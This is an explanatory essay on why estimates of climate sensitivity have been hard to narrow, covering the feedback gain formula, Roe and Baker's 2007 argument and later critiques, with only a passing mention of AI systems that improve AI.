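# Feedback amplification: why uncertainty about climate sensitivity has been hard to narrow, and whether AI risk is alike

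## Feedback, gain and a range that did not move, 1979 to 2007

Feedback amplification happens when part of a system's response adds to its own cause, making the total response larger than the original push alone would produce. This happens in the Earth's climate, where scientists measure the result as climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level. They have tried for decades to narrow their estimates of this number, with modest success, and some attribute the difficulty to the feedback itself. Arguments about AI systems that help build better AI systems involve a similar loop, but have a far shorter record behind them.

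In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences convened a panel of nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney. Its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), put climate sensitivity near 3 °C, within a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. Its next report (IPCC, 2007) gave 2 to 4.5 °C, with a most likely value of about 3 °C. After 28 years of faster computers, new satellites and many more researchers, only the lower end of the range had changed, rising by half a degree.

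To set the 1979 range, Charney and colleagues met for five days and relied mainly on five computer simulations, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at a government laboratory in Princeton and two from James Hansen's group at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. The simulated warming ran from about 2 to 3.9 °C. The panel suspected that Manabe's models understated some feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them, so it took 2 °C from Manabe's group as a floor and 3.5 °C, from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, as a ceiling. It then subtracted 0.5 °C at the bottom, having found no sign of a strong cooling feedback, and added 1 °C at the top because of doubts about high clouds. The panel called the bounds it drew from the models "at best informed guesses".

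The same range also meant different things in different reports. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* that the 1979 panel did not try to state the probability that the true value lay inside its range. The 2001 report used the word "likely" for the range only loosely. By 2007 the word had a fixed meaning, at least a two-in-three chance. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, that Charney's panel had greatly underestimated its uncertainty, so later gains in knowledge made the error bars more accurate without changing their size.

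Dessler's point is persuasive, given how little the panel had to work with, but it does not fully explain why the range stayed the same. The scatter among climate models does not depend on anyone's judgement about how wide an error bar should be, and it hardly shrank either. According to the IPCC, the standard deviation across models was 0.78 °C in the mid-1990s, 0.92 °C in 2001 and 0.69 °C in 2007. (These were the models that research groups happened to have built, and nobody designed the collection to sample the uncertainty.) Lahn's *Boundary Objects* recounts a 1998 sociological analysis by van der Sluijs and colleagues, which described climate sensitivity as an unusually stable "boundary object", meaning a shared notion that lets modellers and policymakers work together without understanding each other's trade. The usefulness of a familiar range may explain some of its persistence, but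 it hardly explains the scatter in the models.

### Forcing, reference warming and feedback

A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the climate system. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation travelling from the surface to space, and doubling its concentration makes the planet take in about 4 watts per square metre more than it gives off. Charney and colleagues estimated that this figure was accurate to within 25 percent. The imbalance warms the planet, and because warmer bodies radiate more, the outflow rises until it matches the inflow again.

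If only temperature changed, the balance would return after about 1.2 °C of warming, called the reference warming, ΔT0. This figure comes from climate models in which only the surface temperature can respond, and *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, 2007) uses it. The 1979 panel got 1 °C from a rougher calculation that treated the Earth as a perfect radiator.

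Some of the changes that warming causes alter the energy balance in turn, and these are called feedbacks. The largest comes from water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas, because warmer air holds more of it. Charney's panel estimated that water vapour alone would double the warming, to about 2 °C. The lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height, is closely tied to water vapour. Where the upper air warms faster than the surface, it sheds more heat to space, which partly offsets the water vapour effect. Models with a strong water vapour feedback tend to have a strong lapse-rate offset, so researchers usually report the two together. A third feedback involves surface reflectivity, or albedo. As snow and ice melt, they expose darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. Including this feedback raised the panel's likely value to 2.4 °C. Clouds are harder to assess because low clouds mostly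 cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds mostly warm it by trapping infrared radiation.

### The gain formula

The feedback factor, f, measures the combined strength of these feedbacks as the fraction of the system's response that feeds back as input. If f is 0.4, each degree of warming causes changes that add another 0.4 °C.

The total follows from adding up the rounds. Doubled carbon dioxide first produces ΔT0. The feedbacks respond to that warming and add f × ΔT0. They respond to the addition as well, and add f² × ΔT0, and so on:

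ΔT = ΔT0 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …)

Call the sum in brackets G. Multiplying G by f shifts every term along by one place, so fG is the same series without its leading 1. Subtracting gives G − fG = 1, and therefore G = 1/(1 − f). So

ΔT = ΔT0 / (1 − f)

G is the gain, the factor by which feedback multiplies the response. The sum settles on a finite value only if f is below 1. At 1 or above, each round is at least as large as the one before and the warming runs away. The real climate does not work in separate rounds, since all the processes run at once, but this makes no difference to the answer. Roe and Baker reach the same formula in a single step, by noting that the final warming must equal the reference warming plus f times the final warming. (Their definitions come from electronics. Some climate papers swap the two terms and use "feedback factor" for the gain.)

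Take ΔT0 as 1.2 °C. With f = 0.4 the warming is 1.2/0.6, or 2.0 °C. With f = 0.65 it is 1.2/0.35, or 3.4 °C, and with f = 0.8 it is 1.2/0.2, or 6.0 °C. Going from 0.65 down to 0.5 would lower the warming by 1.0 °C; going up by the same amount, to 0.8, raises it by 2.6 °C. The rounds explain why. At f = 0.4 they die away fast, and the first five terms of the series supply 99 percent of the total. At f = 0.8 those five terms supply only two-thirds, and a long run of later rounds makes up the rest. Equal steps in f show the effect plainly:

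| Feedback factor f | Gain | Warming (°C) | Added by the last 0.1 of f (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

The feedback factors of separate processes add together, but the warmings they cause do not. One set of climate models that Roe and Baker cite has average factors of 0.42 for water vapour and lapse rate combined, 0.11 for surface reflectivity and 0.17 for clouds, a total of 0.70. Acting alone, the cloud feedback would add about a quarter of a degree to the reference warming. Added to the other two, it raises the warming from 2.6 to 4.0 °C, an increase nearly six times as large. The other feedbacks amplify an error in the cloud factor in the same way, so a modest feedback can dominate the uncertainty in the total.

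Climate scientists often describe the same system with the feedback parameter, λ, which is the change in the Earth's net energy intake per degree of warming. For a stable climate λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more energy than it gains. Sherwood and colleagues liken it to the stiffness of a spring. Positive feedbacks reduce that stiffness, which reaches zero at f = 1. Climate sensitivity is the forcing divided by −λ. Without feedbacks, λ would be about −3.3 watts per square metre per degree. A feedback factor of 0.65 leaves 35 percent of that, about −1.17, and dividing a forcing of 4 watts per square metre by 1.17 gives 3.4 °C again.

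The asymmetry that the formula produces already appears in the 1979 report. From simple models, Charney and colleagues estimated the stiffness at 1.7 watts per square metre per degree, plus or minus 0.8. When converted to warming, this symmetrical error gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5 °C, which extends 0.8 °C below the likely value of 2.4 °C and 2.1 °C above it. The panel's headline estimate of 3 °C, plus or minus 1.5 °C, does not show this asymmetry.

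By the same formula, the 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C corresponds to feedback factors from 0.2 to 0.73, and the 2007 range of 2 to 4.5 °C to factors from 0.4 to 0.73. The range of feedback factors therefore shrank by more than a third, while the temperature range shrank by a sixth. The comparison is loose because the 1979 range had no stated probability, but it suggests that scientists had learned more about the feedbacks than the change in the temperature range indicates.

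### What narrowing can mean

Whether research has narrowed an estimate depends on the measure used. The distance between the low and high ends of the interval may shrink, the upper bound may fall (say from 4.5 to 4 °C), or the probability of warming beyond a fixed level (such as 4.5 °C) may drop.

The spread of an estimate can shrink without lowering the chance of high warming, and that chance can fall without lowering the estimate's upper bound. Suppose an estimate puts a 10 percent chance below 2 °C and a 10 percent chance above 4.5 °C. If new evidence rules out everything below 2 °C and leaves the relative likelihood of the other values unchanged, the spread shrinks, but the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C rises to about 11 percent because the remaining probabilities must still add up to 100 percent. Or suppose there is a 20 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C and a 5 percent chance of more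 than 8 °C. If new evidence cuts the 20 to 10 and leaves the 5 unchanged, the level that the warming has a 95 percent chance of staying under is still 8 °C. In 2007 the IPCC narrowed the spread but kept the same upper bound, and it added that it still could not exclude values substantially above 4.5 °C.

The upper end causes special trouble if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls off slowly, as a power of the value rather than exponentially. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 44, and for four standard deviations it is about 1 in 30,000. If the chance of exceeding a value is instead inversely proportional to that value, doubling the threshold only halves the chance. A tail that fat has no finite standard deviation, which is one reason to describe such estimates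 by ranges and by chances of exceeding a level.

### Explanations before 2007

Part of the difficulty lay in the observations. Nobody can measure climate sensitivity directly, so researchers infer it from quantities they can measure, such as the warming since the nineteenth century. The IPCC explained that most such quantities change less and less as sensitivity rises. Planets with sensitivities of 6 °C and 8 °C would have looked much alike over the twentieth century, because the extra warming would still have been to come. The record was also short, and scientists had poor estimates of how much heat the ocean had taken up and how much cooling had come from aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight. These problems made the upper bound far harder to constrain than the lower one.

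Most of the discussion concerned the physics. Some researchers blamed poor understanding of individual processes, above all clouds. In a review, Bony and colleagues (2006) attributed the range mainly to differences in the internal processes that amplify or dampen the response, and wrote that it could be even wider than the usual figures. The IPCC's 2007 findings fit this account. Confidence in the combined water vapour and lapse-rate feedback had increased, while clouds, especially low ones, remained the main source of disagreement between models. If this explanation is complete, better knowledge of clouds should narrow the range.

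Others pointed to interactions among the processes. The IPCC described two experiments that altered the settings of the same British climate model. Murphy and colleagues varied 29 settings and assumed that the separate effects would add up, but Stainforth and colleagues changed several key settings together and found that the effects did not combine that way. Studying each process in isolation would therefore miss part of the uncertainty, although interactions can also reduce uncertainty, as the offset between water vapour and lapse rate does.

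The last of the three physical explanations was chaos. Small differences in the state of the turbulent atmosphere grow into large ones. This alone need not make a long-run average uncertain, since averages are much steadier than the weather. The worry was that a chaotic system might also have thresholds beyond which the climate jumps abruptly to a different state, and theorists understood such behaviour poorly. Roe and Baker listed all three explanations, then argued that the gain formula itself was an explanation "far more fundamental than any of these".

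## Roe and Baker's 2007 argument that the uncertainty is built in

Roe and Baker, both at the University of Washington, set out to explain the shape of the published estimates of climate sensitivity. Whether the estimates came from modern observations, reconstructions of past climates or computer models, their distributions looked much alike, with a peak somewhere between 2 and 4.5 °C and a long tail of small probabilities at much higher values. Roe and Baker argued that any system with strongly positive feedback will produce this shape, whatever the details of its clouds or oceans.

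The paper makes two separate claims, called amplification and insensitivity here. Amplification is the claim that a small uncertainty in the feedback factor f becomes a large uncertainty in the warming. Insensitivity is the claim that reducing the uncertainty in f would barely change the chance of warming just above the IPCC's range. Amplification follows from the gain formula with one line of calculus. Insensitivity depends on how uncertain f is to begin with and on the part of the temperature range in question.

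### The distribution of warming

Roe and Baker described the uncertainty in f by a normal distribution with mean f̄ and standard deviation σ, the feedback spread. They chose the normal curve because it is customary and makes the algebra easy, and said their general results did not depend on it. The economist Weitzman later offered a reason for the choice in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2009): f is a sum of separate feedbacks, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution.

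The next step turns the distribution of f into a distribution of warming. Each value of f below 1 corresponds to exactly one value of ΔT, so the probability that f falls in a narrow interval equals the probability that the warming falls in the matching interval. Solving the gain formula for f gives f = 1 − ΔT0/ΔT, and differentiating this shows that one degree of warming matches an interval of f about ΔT0/ΔT² wide. With ΔT0 at 1.2 °C, the interval is 0.30 wide near 2 °C, 0.075 near 4 °C and only 0.019 near 8 °C. A thin slice of the normal curve therefore has to cover a wide stretch of high temperatures. Multiplying the normal density by this width gives the paper's equation 3:

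h(ΔT) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] × (ΔT0 / ΔT²) × exp{ −½ [(1 − f̄ − ΔT0/ΔT) / σ]² }

Once ΔT0 is fixed, the curve depends only on f̄ and σ. For their main illustration, Roe and Baker took f̄ = 0.65 and σ = 0.13, which they considered typical of climate models. The median warming is 3.4 °C. The 5th and 95th percentiles of f are about 0.44 and 0.86, and the gain formula converts these to warming of about 2.1 and 8.6 °C. (These figures leave out the 0.4 percent of the normal curve that lies at f = 1 or above.) The range extends 1.3 °C below the median and about 5 °C above it. The most likely single value is 2.8 °C. Equation 3 gives a probability of about 26 percent for warming above 4.5 °C and 6 percent for warming above 8 °C, but only 3 percent for warming below 2 °C.

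In *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed the same distortion by simulation. He drew 10,000 values of f from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, and computed the gain for each. The lowest quarter of the gains ran from 1.3 to 2.1, and the highest quarter ran from 3.0 to almost 26.

### Amplification

For a small error in f, the error in the gain is the error in f multiplied by the slope of the curve 1/(1 − f). That slope is 1/(1 − f)², the square of the gain, so

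δG ≈ G² × σ

At a gain of 3, which corresponds to 3.6 °C of warming, an error in f produces an error nine times as large in the gain. At a gain of 1.25 (f = 0.2), the multiplier is only about 1.6. Multiplying by ΔT0 converts the error in the gain to degrees. A spread of 0.13 in f then means an error of about 1.3 °C in Roe and Baker's main case, about five times the quarter of a degree it would mean if f̄ were 0.2 and the warming 1.5 °C.

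The rule assumes a small σ, and at σ = 0.13 it already misses the asymmetry in the warming. Lowering f by one standard deviation reduces the warming by 0.9 °C, while raising f by the same amount increases it by 2.0 °C. The rule gives 1.3 °C in both directions.

Since the feedback factors add, only their combined spread enters the formula, and a feedback's average strength has no bearing on how much uncertainty it contributes. Roe and Baker took their values from two comparisons of climate models, one by Colman in 2003 and one by Soden and Held in 2006:

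| Feedback | Colman: mean ± spread | Soden and Held: mean ± spread |
|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Surface reflectivity | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Clouds | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 |
| Total | 0.70 ± 0.14 | 0.62 ± 0.13 |

Roe and Baker noted in slides for a talk on the paper that the individual feedbacks were uncorrelated among the models, so their errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares. Clouds then account for a little over 60 percent of the variance of f in Colman's set and nearly 90 percent in Soden and Held's. In Colman's set, surface reflectivity is about a quarter as strong a feedback as water vapour and lapse rate combined, but it contributes as much uncertainty.

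Roe and Baker allowed σ to represent incomplete understanding of the physics, error in the observations used to estimate f, or real variation in the strength of the feedbacks. Research can reduce the first two but not the third. The climate scientist James Annan (2007), in a blog post titled *Roe and Baker*, thought the idea of real variation muddled. He proposed a thought experiment in which people double carbon dioxide, hold it there for 200 years and then measure the average temperature over 30 years. He argued that repeating this in a model from different starting conditions would change the result by less than 0.1 °C. The range of sensitivity estimates is several degrees wide, so most of σ is better read as ignorance than as real variation.

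### Insensitivity

Roe and Baker plotted equation 3 for spreads (σ) from 0.30 down to 0.10, keeping f̄ at 0.65. The median is 3.4 °C in every case because σ does not affect it. The table gives the chance that warming falls in each of four bands, calculated from equation 3 after removing the part of the curve at f = 1 or above and rescaling the rest.

| Feedback spread σ | Below 2 °C | 2 to 4.5 °C | 4.5 to 8 °C | Above 8 °C |
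|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23% | 46% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 11% | 58% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 3% | 71% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 79% | 18% | 2% |

The insensitivity claim concerns climate sensitivities from 4.5 to 8 °C. The probability of a value in this band stays between 16 and 20 percent as σ falls to a third of its starting value. Over that span, narrowing the distribution of f moves some probability out of the band toward the middle of the range, but a roughly equal amount moves in from above 8 °C.

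The result does not depend on the far tail of the normal curve, which nobody should take literally. In the paper's supplement, Roe and Baker deleted every value of f that gives more than 8 °C and rescaled the rest. The chance of more than 5 °C then stayed between about 12 and 16 percent for every σ they plotted, varying even less with σ than it had with the tail included.

From this, Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in physics and observation "will not yield large reductions in the envelope of climate sensitivity". They thought this was a likely reason three decades of work had not narrowed the range, and they predicted that the next IPCC range would not differ much from the 2007 one.

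The conclusion is broader than the calculation supports. The chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C holds steady, but over the same reduction in σ the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 15 to 2 percent, and the chance of warming within the IPCC's range rises from 46 to 79 percent. Roe and Baker acknowledged the decline in the far tail, but most people would say both changes narrow the envelope. Hannart (2009) later made this the main objection, arguing that the envelope seems insensitive to σ only because of an unusual definition of uncertainty.

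The calculation also assumes that f stays the same as the planet warms. If feedbacks weakened with warming, the high tail would shrink. A warmer planet radiates heat more efficiently, and water vapour adds less to the greenhouse effect as the air grows moister, but Roe and Baker found that together these effects lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02. Eliminating the skew would take changes about 25 times as large. They said that other interactions between feedbacks might add a spread of about 0.1 in f, and that measuring these interactions would be far harder than measuring the feedbacks themselves. They therefore suggested that there may be a practical limit to how well anyone can predict climate sensitivity.

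### Fits to published estimates

Roe and Baker then compared equation 3 with other researchers' published distributions. The most elaborate was based on about 5,700 versions of the model and came from climateprediction.net, the project behind Stainforth and colleagues' experiment with altered settings. Equation 3 matched this distribution quite well with the feedback values from Colman and from Soden and Held, which came from other models. It matched more closely with f̄ = 0.67 and σ = 0.12, which Roe and Baker chose to fit the project's own results. In their talk, they concluded that anyone who knows the feedback factors and their uncertainties does not need 10,000 model runs.

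Roe and Baker also fitted their curve to the results of six other studies, which used a wide variety of methods, and in most cases it matched the published curve well. The fitted values of f̄ ranged from 0.15 to 0.86, and those of σ from 0.10 to 0.35. One study had published three distributions, and fitting them required three quite different pairs of values.

The match to climateprediction.net is the better evidence, because the feedback values came from elsewhere. The other fits are weaker support than they look. Roe and Baker found f̄ and σ by matching the position and height of each curve's peak, so agreement near the peak was guaranteed and only the rest of the curve tested the equation. Some of the differences they saw were in the tail. One of the six curves came from an equation with the same form as equation 3, so it was almost certain to fit. The comparison shows that a linear feedback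 model can describe a wide range of estimates, but not whether those estimates put the right amount of probability in the tail.

Roe and Baker acknowledged this gap in their talk. Under the heading "What's wrong about this?" they wrote that their conclusions came from a modelling perspective and did not use observations of what actually happens. According to a post published the day the paper appeared on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, it would be "quite wrong" to take the paper as showing that climate sensitivity is effectively unknowable, since evidence from past climates might rule out some of the high values. In a 2008 review, Knutti and Hegerl were closer to Roe and Baker's view. They considered the lower limit well constrained but saw fundamental difficulties in ruling out values above 4.5 °C.

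### The tail near f = 1

The long tail of equation 3 is also fat in the strict sense. Warming exceeds some large value x only if f lies between 1 − ΔT0/x and 1, a strip of width ΔT0/x. For large x the strip is so thin that the probability density of f is almost constant across it, and close to its value at f = 1, written h(1). The chance is therefore approximately

P(ΔT > x) ≈ h(1) × ΔT0 / x

The reasoning does not use the normal curve, and it applies to any distribution that leaves some probability density at f = 1.

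With f̄ = 0.65 and σ = 0.13, h(1) is about 0.08 and the chance of warming exceeding x °C approaches 0.1/x as x grows. In Equation 3, the chance falls by nearly three-quarters between 10 and 20 °C, from 3.5 to 0.9 percent, but only halves between 80 and 160 °C, from 0.14 to 0.07 percent. The mean of such a distribution is infinite, because far out in the tail each further doubling of the warming adds the same amount to the average, here about 0.07 °C, without end. Such extreme temperatures have no physical meaning, since the linear formula would fail long before the planet reached them. The chance of 4.5 to 8 °C, the range that worries policymakers, comes mostly from ordinary values of f around 0.8 rather than from the fat tail.

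The normal curve also extends past f = 1, where the gain formula gives a negative warming. Roe and Baker called such values unphysical and in their supplement treated the gain as undefined there, but they did not explain in the paper how to handle this part of the curve. It holds 0.4 percent of the probability in the main case but 12 percent at σ = 0.30. Annan repeated another blogger's complaint that nobody could seriously believe in large negative sensitivities, and added that he could find no theoretical or practical basis for cutting off a normal curve at 1. Weitzman, who used Roe and Baker's argument, also thought they had left it "somewhat dangling" on this point.

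In their talk, Roe and Baker conceded that the distribution of f cannot strictly be normal, but said that any reasonable distribution would do. Any reasonable distribution does produce the skew, but the far tail depends entirely on how the distribution behaves as f approaches 1. If the density reaches zero below 1, the tail ends at a maximum warming. If it falls linearly to zero at 1, the chance of warming exceeding x falls as 1/x², so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Observations of the present climate cannot settle which shape is right.

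Their supplement also discusses the choice of a prior, the probabilities that a researcher assigns before looking at the data. Equation 3 follows from starting with all values of f equally likely and then updating on a measurement of f with a normally distributed error. Some studies instead started with all values of climate sensitivity equally likely, which removes the factor 1/ΔT² and makes the tail even fatter. With a spread of 0.13 in f, the curve never falls to zero but levels off at about 3 percent of its peak, so the researcher has to choose an upper limit. The IPCC had noted in 2007 that treating all feedback values as equally likely means not treating all sensitivities as equally likely. The choice of prior affected the answer because observations only weakly constrained the upper end.

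### Earlier statements

Little of the mathematics was new in 2007. In *Climate Sensitivity*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1984) worked through a case with two equal feedbacks. Each would raise the warming by 50 percent on its own, but together they triple it. Hansen and colleagues concluded more generally that where strong positive feedback already exists, a moderate additional feedback may raise climate sensitivity a great deal. They also named clouds as the largest source of uncertainty.

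The post on RealClimate credited the same result to Hansen's group and to a 1988 paper by the climate modeller Michael Schlesinger, and called Roe and Baker's version probably the most succinct and accessible to date. Weitzman traced the idea to at least a 1985 paper by Wigley and Schlesinger. Roe and Baker referred readers to a 2006 chapter by Allen, Andronova and colleagues, *Observational constraints on climate sensitivity*, for the origin of the long tail.

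Torn and Harte (2006), in *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming*, had also said that a symmetrical uncertainty in any feedback skews the distribution of warming towards high temperatures. They studied a feedback that climate sensitivity leaves out, in which a warmer world releases extra carbon dioxide and methane. Using ice-core records, they estimated that this feedback would raise the lower end of a 1.5 to 4.5 °C range of warming to 1.6 °C and the upper end to 6.0 °C.

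Roe and Baker added the compact equation, the comparison with published distributions and the insensitivity claim. The last was the most original and drew the strongest objections.

### Uses in economics and policy

Weitzman applied the formula to the economics of climate damage. He considered the case where the probability density of f falls to zero at f = 1, so that runaway warming has zero probability. If the density falls linearly near that point, the variance of the warming is still infinite, and so is the average of its square. Economists often assume that damage grows with the square of the temperature change, which would make the expected damage from doubling carbon dioxide infinite.

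The policy implications of this result depend on further assumptions, including how economists model the damage from warming. Many economic models treat warming as a percentage loss of consumption, which matters less as people grow richer. Weitzman instead subtracted the damage directly from human welfare, arguing that this suits losses that money cannot replace, such as health or biodiversity. In one of his examples, people would give up 0.4 percent of their present consumption to avoid 4 °C of warming in 150 years under the usual method, and 7.5 percent under his.

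The other assumption concerns time. The oceans absorb heat slowly, so very high warming takes a very long time to arrive. The variance is therefore finite at any given date and grows without limit only in the distant future. Economists normally give distant harms less weight, but Weitzman showed that if they cannot rule out a discount rate close to zero, the present value of the expected damage can again grow without limit. He described the argument as a loose chain of reasoning in applied theory. It is weakest when f is just below 1, where the linear model is least trustworthy. However, his case for taking high warming seriously does not depend on an infinite result. Across the 22 published distributions that the IPCC cited in 2007, the level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded had a median of 6.4 °C.

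In "Call Off the Quest", a commentary that *Science* published alongside Roe and Baker's paper, Myles Allen and David Frame argued that scientists should stop trying to find an upper bound for climate sensitivity, because policy does not need one. If governments set a permanent limit on carbon dioxide, such as 450 parts per million, the eventual warming depends heavily on an unknown sensitivity. If they revise the limit as the planet warms, they can correct for a high sensitivity before most of its effects arrive, because the higher the sensitivity, the longer the full warming takes.

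The RealClimate post agreed that targets should be open to revision, but objected to Allen and Frame's assumption that governments can always tighten them later. It argued that delay would make an overshoot very likely and the correction very expensive, and favored starting with a ceiling well below 450 parts per million. Annan more bluntly accused Allen and Frame of deciding that the question was uninteresting after failing to make progress on it. Weitzman also opposed giving up on the long run, because his own results made it potentially decisive for policy.

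## Objections and replies, 2009 to 2013

The first detailed objection to Roe and Baker's paper came from Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), climate researchers in France. In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, they accepted that feedback amplifies uncertainty in f, but rejected the claim that reducing this uncertainty would do little to narrow the range of predicted warming. They found it odd that one paper made both claims, because if feedback magnifies uncertainty in f, reducing that uncertainty should reduce the uncertainty in warming by a magnified amount.

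### Two measures of uncertainty

Hannart and colleagues traced the puzzle to Roe and Baker's use of two different measures of uncertainty. Roe and Baker measured the uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, σ, but the uncertainty in the warming by the chance that it falls between 4.5 and 8 °C. Hannart and colleagues confirmed that this chance hardly changes, staying between 0.18 and 0.20 as σ falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but objected that the chance of landing in a fixed band does not measure how wide a distribution is.

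Hannart and colleagues illustrated the point with an example unrelated to climate. A draw from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has about a 2 percent chance of landing between 1 and 3, because almost every draw falls below 1. The chance rises to 24 percent at a standard deviation of 2, then falls to 21 percent at 3 and 8 percent at 10, because a very wide curve scatters most draws outside any fixed band. Between standard deviations of 1.5 and 3, the curve doubles in width but the chance hardly changes. The same rise and fall occurs for any band just above the centre of any distribution. Roe and Baker's values of σ lay near the peak, which is why Hannart and colleagues called the insensitivity to σ a mathematical artefact.

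For small uncertainties, textbook measures of spread, such as the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), all obey the amplification rule, which makes the spread of the warming proportional to the spread of the feedback, f. Roe and Baker used this rule to show how much uncertainty in the warming comes from uncertainty in f. Hannart and colleagues pointed out that, by the same rule, reducing the spread of f reduces the spread of the warming proportionally.

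For larger uncertainties the rule needs a correction, which makes the spread of warming fall faster than the spread of f for any symmetrical distribution of f. Hannart and colleagues derived the correction exactly for the interquartile range. They also tried distributions of f that stay below 1 and give the warming a finite standard deviation, which Roe and Baker's curve lacks. If 1 − f follows a lognormal distribution (meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve), halving the spread of f from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the standard deviation of the warming from about 1.45 to 0.66 °C.

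The same halving can be carried through Roe and Baker's own equation, again with f̄ at 0.65 and leaving out the part of the curve at f = 1 or above:

| Feedback spread σ | Middle half of the distribution (°C) | 5–95% range (°C) | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C | Chance above 4.5 °C | Chance above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4–5.1 | 1.8–15.1 | 19% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 2.7–4.6 | 2.1–8.6 | 20% | 26% | 6% |
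| 0.10 | 2.9–4.2 | 2.3–6.5 | 18% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 3.0–3.9 | 2.6–4.9 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

Halving σ, the spread of f, from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the 25–75% range of climate sensitivity by half and the 5–95% range by nearly two-thirds. The chance of more than 4.5 °C falls from 26 to 10 percent, and the chance of more than 8 °C falls about fiftyfold. The chance of 4.5 to 8 °C stays flat until σ reaches 0.10, then halves by 0.065. Hannart and colleagues thought climate science might already have reached the range where this chance falls faster, because they put the spread of f among current models at about 0.09, not 0.13.

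The table holds f̄ at 0.65, as did both sides in the dispute, but research that narrows the uncertainty in f will usually shift f̄ too. If σ fell to 0.065 and f̄ rose to 0.70, the chance of more than 4.5 °C would rise from 26 to 30 percent; if f̄ fell to 0.60 instead, it would drop to 2 percent. Nobody can know in advance which way f̄ will move. Averaged over all the results a study might return, the chance must equal today's 26 percent, or today's figure would already be wrong. Better knowledge of f can therefore be expected to narrow the range, but not to lower the chance of high warming.

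### The reply of 2011

In *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and the physicist Kyle Armour (2011) asked what it would take to make the distribution symmetrical. They measured its asymmetry by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. A symmetrical distribution has a ratio of 1. Roe and Baker's standard case, with percentiles of 2.1, 3.4 and 8.6 °C, has a ratio of 4.0.

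To bring the score down to 2.0 by narrowing f alone, σ has to fall to about 0.07. To bring it to 1.0, σ has to fall more than ten-thousandfold. Roe and Armour took this as evidence that the asymmetry will not go away under any realistic improvement, and on the asymmetry they are right. But a score of 1 is a strange target. Apart from the sliver of the curve beyond f = 1, the score equals

(1 − f̄ + 1.645σ) / (1 − f̄ − 1.645σ)

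and this exceeds 1 whenever σ exceeds zero. With σ at 0.01, the 5–95% range would run from 3.3 to 3.6 °C and the score would still be 1.1. A policymaker handed that range would have no reason to care that it leans to one side.

Roe and Armour also argued from observations. In the simplest method, researchers multiply the observed warming by the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, then divide by the net forcing so far, which is the forcing to date minus the heat still flowing into the ocean. They took the observed warming as 0.76 ± 0.11 °C, the forcing from a doubling as 3.7 watts per square metre, and the net forcing as 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. The central values give a sensitivity of about 3.1 °C. Raising the net forcing by one standard deviation lowers the sensitivity to 1.9 °C, while reducing it by one standard deviation raises the sensitivity to 8.0 °C. The uncertain quantity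 is again in the denominator and can come close to zero. The resulting distribution for sensitivity has an asymmetry score of 6.0 and a 95th percentile of 12.1 °C.

Roe and Armour then showed that the two methods are versions of one calculation. The observed warming and the ocean's heat uptake are fairly well known, so an error in the forcing leads directly to an error in 1 − f. With the figures above, the observations imply f of about 0.64, almost the same as in the climate models, but with a much wider spread of about 0.22. Most of the forcing error comes from aerosols and is roughly symmetrical, so the uncertainty in f should be roughly symmetrical too. This was a reply to critics who doubted the bell curve for f. Roe and Armour also argued that the current models covered too little of the uncertainty in past forcing, and therefore in f, which makes agreement among models a poor guide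 to how well f is known. That argument also bears on the 0.09 of Hannart and colleagues.

Roe and Armour partly conceded the main point, though. Roe and Baker had written in 2007 that the breadth of the distribution was relatively insensitive to lower uncertainty. Roe and Armour now wrote that with less uncertainty the range, "however measured", does get smaller. They still maintained that the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C was "stubbornly persistent", explaining that the peak of the distribution moves to higher values as σ falls. By Roe and Baker's equation, the most likely warming is 2.4 °C at σ = 0.20, 2.8 °C at 0.13 and 3.2 °C at 0.065. Some of the probability that leaves the far tail moves to values not far below 4.5 °C.

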